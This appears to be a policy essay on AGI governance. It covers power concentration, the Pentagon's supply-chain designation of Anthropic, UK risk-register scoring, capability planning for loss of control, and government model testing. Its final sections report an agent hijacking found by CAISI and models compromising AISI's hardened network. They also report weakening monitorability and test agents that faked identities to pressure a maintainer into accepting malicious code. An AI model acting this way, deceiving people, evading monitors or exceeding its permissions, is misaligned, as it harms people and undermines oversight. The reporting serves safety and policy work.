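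### A government that needs fewer people

A ruler who wants to arrest opponents needs officials to find them, police to detain them and soldiers to face the crowds that follow. Some of those people may refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. The main argument for limiting the state is that AI could do much of this work without such resistance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two checks on governments that depend on human labour. A government can't treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. The public can also protest or, as a last resort, revolt. Automated forces would weaken the first check, and AI surveillance would weaken the second by letting the state predict unrest and stop it early.

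A dictator could also make repression more dependable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an automated army and police force built to follow orders with total loyalty. Someone could take over such a force by planting hidden instructions while it is being built or by hacking it later. The plotters might be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built it, or leaders already in office staging a "self-coup".

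Dictatorships have usually found enough people to serve them, so human reluctance has never been a reliable protection. Every government's army also still needs soldiers. But a government doesn't need robots to replace the clerks and analysts who run a surveillance programme, so that part of the danger could come much sooner than an army without soldiers. It would also be hard to notice, because a government can automate one office at a time for good reasons.

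An essay by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also proposed a strong federal regulator, warns that AGI could make the state either too powerful or too weak. A state could use AGI to monitor almost unlimited amounts of data about its citizens. But if criminals and companies adopt AGI while public bodies lag behind, the state could become unable to protect anyone. Simply forbidding the government to use AGI would therefore also be risky.

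The essay recommends three kinds of safeguard. Privacy technology and explainable systems would let people check automated decisions, a human official would have to approve the most serious ones, and governments would rehearse governing in a world full of advanced AI. Human approval matters most to the argument about coups, because the official can refuse. Still, a ruler can replace one official much more easily than a thousand clerks, and the official may approve decisions too quickly to examine them.

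Companies could also abuse AGI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model, gradually use it to gather power, and might eventually seize the government. Unlike a traditional coup, this would need only a handful of conspirators. Limits on the state would not stop them. A state-run project would take control of the model away from the executive, but it would give similar access to a small group inside the government, which would have the state's legal authority and fewer rivals able to expose it.

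### Cato's case against unbounded authority

Libertarians make a narrower argument that doesn't depend on AGI. In October 2026 the Cato Institute complained that the government had spent the year writing duties for AI companies and almost none for itself. According to Cato, the US executive can impose serious penalties on a developer without:

- a specific statute that limits the power;
- a threshold that the evidence must meet;
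- published reasons;
- a way to appeal.

Cato's main example is the export-control order against Anthropic in June. Emil Michael of the Super Intelligence Force said the government would probably use such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato argues that an agreement made under such a threat isn't really voluntary. It adds that a president who blocked a model for its politics would be punishing speech that the First Amendment protects.

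Most of Cato's argument is persuasive, and its remedies would not stop the government from acting on real dangers. De Mooy, who wants more government review of models, asks for nearly the same remedies. Cato goes too far only when it claims that secrecy leaves companies unable to go to court. Anthropic has gone to court twice over another of the government's powers and won once.

Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) proposes that developers train their models to respect people's liberty. The libertarian magazine distrusts both regulation and government control. A model that refused to help with mass surveillance would protect people even if the law did not. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how the government may respond to a model with built-in limits.

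### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. That September it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's court petition (*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

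On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the appeals ruling. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

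Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban that stopped defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Lin found that the supply chain risk designation broke the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to a law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Cato, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others had supported Anthropic in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

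The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

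Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its contract terms through training. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and the two sides had argued over whether the restrictions covered an overseas military operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on the company's opinions.

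Some of the factual support for this reasoning looks weak. Anthropic had already resolved the refused tasks, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any software supplier.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat.

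The Pentagon's side also has a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but can't expect to sell the military a critical system and keep control over lawful uses of it. An elected government has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the armed forces fight. But the Pentagon could have acted on that principle by ending its own contract. Designating Anthropic a security risk also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

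The case also undermines Reason's remedy. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain government requests has done almost exactly what the majority treated as a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling could turn a law once aimed at hostile suppliers into a tool against any domestic company whose restrictions hinder the government.

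Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Until it does, Lin's permanent injunction covers one designation while the other still binds defence contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government needed only one designation to survive.

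### Who could stop a state project?

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safety features mainly to prevent accidents and theft, and she leaves concentration of power outside her paper's scope. Her board would judge whether a model was technically safe but would have no say over what the government used it for, so a reliable system for tracking journalists could pass every checkpoint. Better control over AI could make abuse easier, since a would-be dictator wants a model that does exactly what its owner says.

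The board would also depend on the president. On a five-member board with no more than three members from one party, a supermajority of four would need at least one vote from outside the president's party. That would be a real check if the members were secure in their jobs. But after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss them, because forbidding a training run looks like executive power. The auditors would be federal employees too. Their reports could go to Congress, which controls the project's money, but the most important findings would probably be secret. (Audits of the AI that governments already use face a similar problem.)

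Hastings-Woodhouse includes an internal coup among the crises that the geopolitics division should plan for, and suggests responding with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That might work against a rogue group of engineers. But a president who led a coup would also be in charge of the response, and an automated army might not contain anyone willing to intervene.

Her most useful protections against abuse may be those that rely on ordinary staff. Hundreds of people who can halt a training run or take a complaint to a panel are harder to control than five board members. Manhattan Project scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, but they had no power to delay it. As AI takes over the research, fewer people will be left to object, so limiting automation would protect against a coup as well as an accident.

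Forethought suggests further limits. The law could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and could forbid the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Forethought concedes that a government could reverse such rules much more easily than it could abolish a set of competing developers. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good. It also asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once the project had enormous power. Hastings-Woodhouse's design includes no good way to prevent this.

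Separate companies provide a check on the government that a state-run project would remove. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in public, keep its other customers and sue. A manager in a state laboratory who refused the same order could resign, but the laboratory would keep the model. The check is limited, because the Pentagon can buy from Anthropic's competitors. Keeping the companies separate would also allow some of the racing that a single project might end. Regulation could slow that race, and it would be easier to repeal a bad regulation than to take AGI back from a government that had misused it.

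## Can AGI risks be ranked in advance?

Whether a government regulates AGI developers or builds AGI itself, it has to decide how much to spend on each danger and which to deal with first. The usual method is to estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then start with those that score worst on the two combined. This works fairly well for floods but much less well for loss of control over AGI. Experts' estimates of how likely that is differ so much that it could rank near the top of the list or near the bottom.

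### How the UK scores its national risks

On 14 July, the UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, and the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score them.

The department responsible for a risk first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of that risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

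The likelihood score depends on the chance that the scenario happens within a set period. The five bands are:

1. under 0.2%
2. 0.2–1%
3. 1–5%
4. 5–25%
5. over 25%

The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, because these threats can change quickly, and five years for all other risks.

The impact levels are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment, and the score depends mainly on the most severe.

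Officials plot both scores on a grid. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen ("disease X") scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register. A national power outage would also be catastrophic but is much less likely. The UK government argues that common scales let planners compare very different threats and decide which to tackle first.

### AI as a chronic risk

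AI is not on this grid, because the government treats it as a chronic risk, like climate change. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 edition that it had left out chronic risks to make the register easier for emergency planners to use.

The UK government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which was published in July 2025 and covers 26 of them. Officials did not score the likelihood of these risks because they thought such methods were poorly suited to slow, systemic problems. The entry on AI discusses biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud and an arms race between countries. It also says AI could help people design bioweapons or carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it describes no event in which people lose control of an AI system.

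The public documents therefore contain no worst-case scenario for loss of control, and no estimate of how likely or damaging it would be, though the classified assessment may have one. AI does affect the register indirectly, because at each update departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, for example how AI lets attackers automate cyberattacks. That is a reasonable way to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks, because both already have acute entries. But loss of control has no acute entry to adjust. The nearest is probably a new one for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage that a faulty software update caused in July 2024.

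The obvious remedy is to add loss of control to the register as an acute risk. The department responsible for it would then have to choose a likelihood band.

### One event in three different bands

This example uses invented estimates. Three experts agree on exactly what a loss-of-control event would look like and how much damage it would do. They disagree only about how likely it is in any one year. If the yearly chance *p* stays the same, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

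| Yearly chance | Chance over five years | Band | Chance over two years | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2 | Just under 0.2% | 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 9.6% | 4 | 4.0% | 3 |

If loss of control would have a catastrophic impact, the most worried expert would put it in the same square of the risk grid as disease X, while the least worried would put it in the lowest likelihood band, where it would be unlikely to get funding.

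A risk's likelihood band can also depend on whether the risk is classed as malicious, as the two-year columns show. Officials would assess a model's accidental escape over five years because it is a non-malicious risk. They would assess a deliberate release over two years, which lowers two of the three estimates by a band even though the yearly chance is the same. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned a parliamentary committee that calculating malicious and non-malicious risks differently could skew planning and funding.

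The yearly chance may also rise as models improve. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every year, the chance over five years is about 3%, which is band 3 rather than band 2. An estimate that is right when an official makes it could therefore be too low well before the next edition of the register.

Impact scores have the opposite problem of varying too little. The scale stops at "catastrophic", so an event that killed everyone would get the same score as a severe pandemic. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely but could end humanity can record the low likelihood on the grid, but not the possibility of extinction.

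The House of Lords committee that heard Vallance's evidence also found, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), that estimates of likelihood for risks in general could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks. Each of the grid's three middle bands covers only a factor of five, so a range that wide can't fit within any of them. The committee concluded that the grid "may be misleading" and could give planners false confidence. At the time, officials assessed every risk over two years. The government has since extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks, which helps with rare events but doesn't reduce the disagreement between experts.

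### How far do experts disagree?

The experts in the example differ by a factor of 200. Real experts also disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which cites a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024. Disagreement about timing is different from disagreement about danger, but it still affects the score, because the chance of losing control of a very capable system within five years depends on whether anyone has built one by then.

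In a study published in 2026 by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts from different countries helped to prioritise AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Mengesha and colleagues cite this study, along with a 2023 forecasting tournament, as evidence that some forecasts put the chance of extreme AI risks well above 1 in 100,000 a year. They say the UK's classified assessment leaves out risks less likely than that.

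Surveys like these are better at showing that a risk belongs on the list than at ranking it. Averaging the three estimates in the example would give a yearly chance of about 0.7%, which would put the risk in band 3, even though none of the three experts believes it belongs there.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) avoids the problem by giving no likelihoods at all. Published in June, it describes five ways that AI might develop by 2030:

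- In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but widely available models still do considerable harm.
- In Augmented Growth, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and labour markets adapt.
- In Transformation Economy, AI is about as capable but pushes people out of most tasks, and much of the profit goes abroad.
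- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

The scenarios combine different answers to six questions about AI's capabilities, who has access to it, security, adoption, jobs and international cooperation. For the original set, written in 2023, officials began with 32 combinations, threw out those that made no sense, and had experts vote on the remaining 13. Departments are supposed to test their policies against all five scenarios. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty.

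One part of the British government therefore declines to estimate how likely these futures are, while another requires a likelihood for every risk on its main list. Both positions are defensible, but they leave a gap in planning. A department can use the scenarios to test whether its policy would still work in Take-Off, but not to work out what emergency powers or staff it would need.

### What went wrong with influenza

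Pandemic planning is the best-documented case of a ranking that misled the UK government. From 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, officials treated pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It put deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000.

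A yearly chance of 3% comes to about 14% over five years, which is well inside band 4. But this estimate rests on only three events in a century, and by a standard statistical calculation, that count is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6 and 8.8 per century. Over five years, the chance could therefore be from 3% to 35%, which spans bands 3 to 5. A risk can be hard to place even with a century of records, and there is no such record for loss of control.

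However, the 2017 register's mistake was about the impact of emerging infectious diseases, not their likelihood. It listed these diseases, which included new coronaviruses, separately from influenza but gave them the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5. Officials thought that influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that a new disease would make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

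So the planners concentrated on influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) summarises the five major flaws that the Inquiry found in risk assessment, and lists reliance on a single scenario first. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms.

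The mistake also spread to other parts of the UK, because all four governments in effect relied on one assessment. Scotland published its own in 2018, but it was largely the UK assessment with Scottish population figures. Wales relied on the UK assessment.

The ranking put a pandemic at the top, and one came, so this history is only partly the defeat for ranking that it is often said to be. The mistake was to assume that one kind of pandemic could stand for all of them. Officials had rehearsed another kind in 2016 with Exercise Alice, which imagined a large outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. Exercise Cygnus, on influenza, showed the same year that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. The House of Lords committee found that the government had not carried out the central lessons of Cygnus by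 the time Covid-19 arrived, a failure that no scoring system would have fixed.

The government has changed its pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is also reviewing the method behind the classified assessment, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and the Cabinet Office expects to apply the results from 2027. Considering several scenarios addresses the influenza mistake. It would also matter for AI, because a plan for a model that escapes onto rented servers might be useless against one that stays where it is and quietly corrupts its developer's research. However, the change will help with loss of control only if the assessment includes loss of control as a risk.

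### Planning for capabilities instead

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to stop relying on forecasts for AGI risks. They propose capability-based planning, in which a government works out what it must be able to do across many possible crises instead of predicting which crisis is most likely. American defence planners, Dutch flood engineers and the supervisors who test whether banks could survive a crash already use versions of this approach.

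A planner can often say what a crisis would require without knowing how likely it is. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers tonight. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the computers' owner shut the model down. A government can check today whether it could meet each of these requirements.

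The first step is to collect scenarios. If planners choose the ones that come to mind, their choices will reflect whatever worries them at the time. The US government made this mistake in the 2000s, when 12 of the 15 scenarios behind its national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues instead take four classes of threat and divide each one using three yes-or-no questions, or axes.

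| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Is the harm intended? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have the AI? |
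| AI and cyberattacks | Is the harm intended? Do only a few actors have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations per class, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they take the most severe. This produces just under 30 scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible, whether or not they are likely. The choice of questions is still a judgement, but anyone can see it and object to it.

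The next step is to list capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models". Raters then assess every capability against every scenario. They start with three gates, each of which takes a yes or a no:

- Applicable (*A*): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (*D*): could a competent government improvise it in time, without preparing beforehand?
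- Necessary (*N*): would the response fail without it, because nothing else could do the job?

They also use three scales, each from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (*E*) runs from no noticeable effect (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3). Side effects (*X*) run from money and effort alone (1) to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger (3). Severity (*S*) rates the scenario, not the capability, as a national crisis (1), a global catastrophe (2) or an existential catastrophe (3). It begins roughly where the register's impact scale ends.

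### A worked example of a no-regret capability

Once the ratings exist, a government can apply whatever rule matches its priorities. The rule that Mengesha and colleagues put first looks for "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many different futures without doing serious damage. The score is the number of scenarios in which

*A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2.

In words, the capability must be relevant, make at least a partial difference, and have less than severe side effects. The table below applies the rule to two capabilities in four scenarios, using invented ratings.

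| Scenario | Crisis team: *A*, *E*, *X* | Counts? | Power to shut a model down: *A*, *E*, *X* | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to rented servers | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 3, 2 | Yes |
| Officials use AI to seize power | 1, 1, 1 | No | 1, 2, 2 | Yes |
| Terrorists release an AI-designed virus | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 0 | No |
| AI agents attack the payment system | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 2, 3 | No |
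| Total | | 3 of 4 | | 2 of 4 |

The crisis team doesn't help against the power grab, because some of its members might be part of the plot, but a court could use the shutdown power against the plotters. The shutdown power doesn't help once a virus is spreading. It would stop the attack on payments, but only by switching off data centres that hospitals also use.

Based on these ratings, the government should set up the crisis team first. A government that cared only about decisive action could require *E* = 3 instead of *E* ≥ 2. The crisis team would then score 0 and the shutdown power 1, which would reverse the order.

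The formula does not fully justify the name "no-regret", because the payments scenario contributes zero to the shutdown power's score however many patients might die in a shutdown. A government could decide not to use the power, but ministers might misjudge that decision in the middle of an attack.

The formula also leaves out *D*, because a capability can be useful without a government having to build it in advance. The best candidate for funding now is a capability that has a high score and that nobody could improvise.

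### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities and tried the method on 13 of them. They did the ratings themselves, and each capability received at most two ratings per scenario.

The most demanding loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 capabilities at the same time, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. Biological scenarios required far fewer. Governments could also improvise less of the response to a loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent state could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. These differences make sense, since states already have public health laboratories and cyber defence centres but have never had to contain a runaway model.

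Two kinds of coordination, getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which containing deployed models qualified in 32% of scenarios and getting institutions to act in just 4%. Containment also separated the existential scenarios from the catastrophic ones. If most rules do agree, a government could start on coordination before settling its arguments about likelihood.

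The exercise was very small, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific ranking tentative. The figure of 12 out of 13 deserves particular caution. It comes from the worst case, and it is higher because a capability also counts as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it. Nobody has ever responded to a loss of control, so a rater who calls something necessary is making an informed guess.

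The full exercise would be far larger. Pairing 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios gives 1,820 pairs, so even two raters per pair would mean 3,640 judgements, most of them requiring written reasons. AI models could do some of the rating, and the team experimented with this, but someone would first have to check the models' judgements against those of experts. Close checking is especially important here because the models would be helping to decide which powers a government needs over AI models.

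The method has gaps that more raters wouldn't fill. It shows what a government needs but doesn't account for what a particular government already has. It also doesn't show when to start building something expensive. To decide that, planners would have to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a test result that triggers new spending, and revisit the scenarios when one appeared.

### Why budgets still need a ranking

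Defenders of the register can reasonably reply that a treasury has to weigh a crisis team and a shutdown power against flood defences as well as against each other, and a table of AI scenarios doesn't show which to fund. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method puts capabilities in a rough order and doesn't allocate resources. The problem gets worse if dealing with loss of control takes a dozen capabilities at once. The first few million pounds might then achieve almost nothing against loss of control but a good deal against biological attacks, where each capability is more useful on its own. To decide whether to pay for the whole dozen, a government has to ask how likely loss of control is.

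Planners who refuse to assign likelihoods still assume them implicitly. Counting every scenario once gives them all equal weight, and the totals then depend on which scenarios the planners happened to include. If the power grab in the worked example is ten times as likely as each of the other scenarios, it gets a weight of 10 and the others get 1. The crisis team now scores 3 out of 13 and the shutdown power 11 out of 13, so the government should build the shutdown power first. Mengesha and colleagues accept this objection too, but answer that adding weights brings back the forecasts they were trying to avoid.

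That answer concedes too much, because the table makes the forecasting easier. The shutdown power ranks above the crisis team if the power grab is more than twice as likely as each of the other scenarios. Experts who can't agree whether a scenario's yearly chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000 may still agree on whether it is more than twice as likely as another. If they can't, the government at least knows which disagreement affects its decision. If a capability ranks first under every weighting that anyone seriously proposes, the government doesn't need to settle the disagreement before acting.

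A register also has uses that don't depend on precise scores. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the House of Lords committee that a regular deadline forces people to act, which continuous monitoring doesn't. An entry gives a risk an owner and a place in the timetable. But a longer list is a worse guide to spending. The register now has 95 risks, and Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, complained to the same committee that the 38 in the 2020 version didn't help much in deciding where resources should go.

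Some countries sort risks by how well they are understood as well as by their scores. The German scholar Ortwin Renn devised a scheme with six classes, and Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of it. Floods are a "Cyclops" because planners understand their severe impact but not their likelihood. Loss of control is closer to "Pandora's box", where both impact and likelihood are uncertain and the damage could be widespread and irreversible. The classes call for different strategies, so an official who put loss of control in that class would not have to estimate its likelihood to within a factor of five.

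The UK already combines ranking with capability-based planning. Officials take the common consequences of the risks in the classified assessment, such as mass casualties or a loss of electricity, and turn them into planning assumptions. The National Capabilities Assessment then checks whether the government could cope with those consequences. Mengesha and colleagues think the National Capabilities Assessment is the only existing way the UK could prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

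A scenario that is missing from the classified assessment can affect the planning assumptions only if some other risk has the same consequences. A loss of control that cut off the electricity would be covered, because planners already prepare for the power outages listed in the assessment. But no flood or pandemic would require the government to find every copy of a model, or to make a cloud company in another country switch off its machines. Unless loss of control has its own entry, nobody has to check whether the government could do those things.

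So the government should give loss of control an entry as an acute risk, with several scenarios and a likelihood given as a range, even if that range covers four of the five bands. The entry would be nearly useless for comparing loss of control with floods, but it would put the right capabilities on the list to be checked. The review of the method would be a convenient time to add it. The Cabinet Office says the review will look at vulnerable people, analytical robustness and the use of several scenarios, but does not mention AI.

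## Who should red-team models, government systems and national plans?

Listing a capability to check achieves little unless someone able to check it does so. Governments call much of this checking red-teaming, but the word covers very different work. People who red-team a model try to get past its safeguards, or to make it help with a weapon or act against its instructions. Those who red-team a government computer system try to break in, and those who red-team a national plan look for the assumption that would make it fail. The best tester for one of these jobs may be a poor choice for another, since a good hacker may have nothing useful to say about a pandemic plan.

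### What AISI and CAISSI test, and on what terms

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems since opening in 2023. Its testing team was then the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). AISI has tested for cyber, chemical and biological abilities from early on. Its listed publications for 2026 also cover whether models would sabotage safety research, how attackers defeat safeguards, and whether the monitors inside AI companies would catch a misbehaving agent.

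In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, withholding such a tool from the public won't protect anyone for long.

No law requires developers to cooperate with AISI, but they give it models by agreement, often before release. AISI has routinely run its cyber tests with the developers' filters switched off to measure the most a model can do. In 2024 AISI said it used the computing power spent on training as one rough guide to which systems to test, and admitted that this could miss dangerous ones.

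CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It has tested OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025 it also examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff found two new security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

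Neither institute needs a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. That month, AISI estimated that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that could test only open models would therefore learn about new hacking abilities roughly half a year late.

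### A hardened network that fell in every completed run

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

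Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no weaknesses planted for models to find. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI recorded whether each model succeeded, how long it took and what it cost, and published the results on 1 December.

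| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models ran without the public versions' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching the network, and AISI had switched off one group of Windows defences that worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur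 writes that AISI plans to test both starting points next time.

Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not give them a human partner, and it thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve the results.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027. He does not think that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that the test showed a model evading a capable security team.

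AISI's other December result is about whether people can monitor such models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make monitoring possible during AISI's tests of unreleased models. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

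AISI reported that month in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. This is a problem for testers as well as developers, because testers often have to read a model's reasoning to find out why it failed a task.

### When the test itself goes wrong

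Testing dangerous abilities is itself risky. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. According to AISI, one agent tried to get malicious code into a software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

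AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it usually did in cyber tests, so they had not escaped from anything. It has since changed its security, though more work remains, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test only weeks earlier, so it is not obvious that developers would host tests more safely. A government that wants many more testers must either accept many more places where this could happen or require them all to use a few secure facilities.

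### Six weeks in which Washington came first

AISI's access also depends on the US government. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

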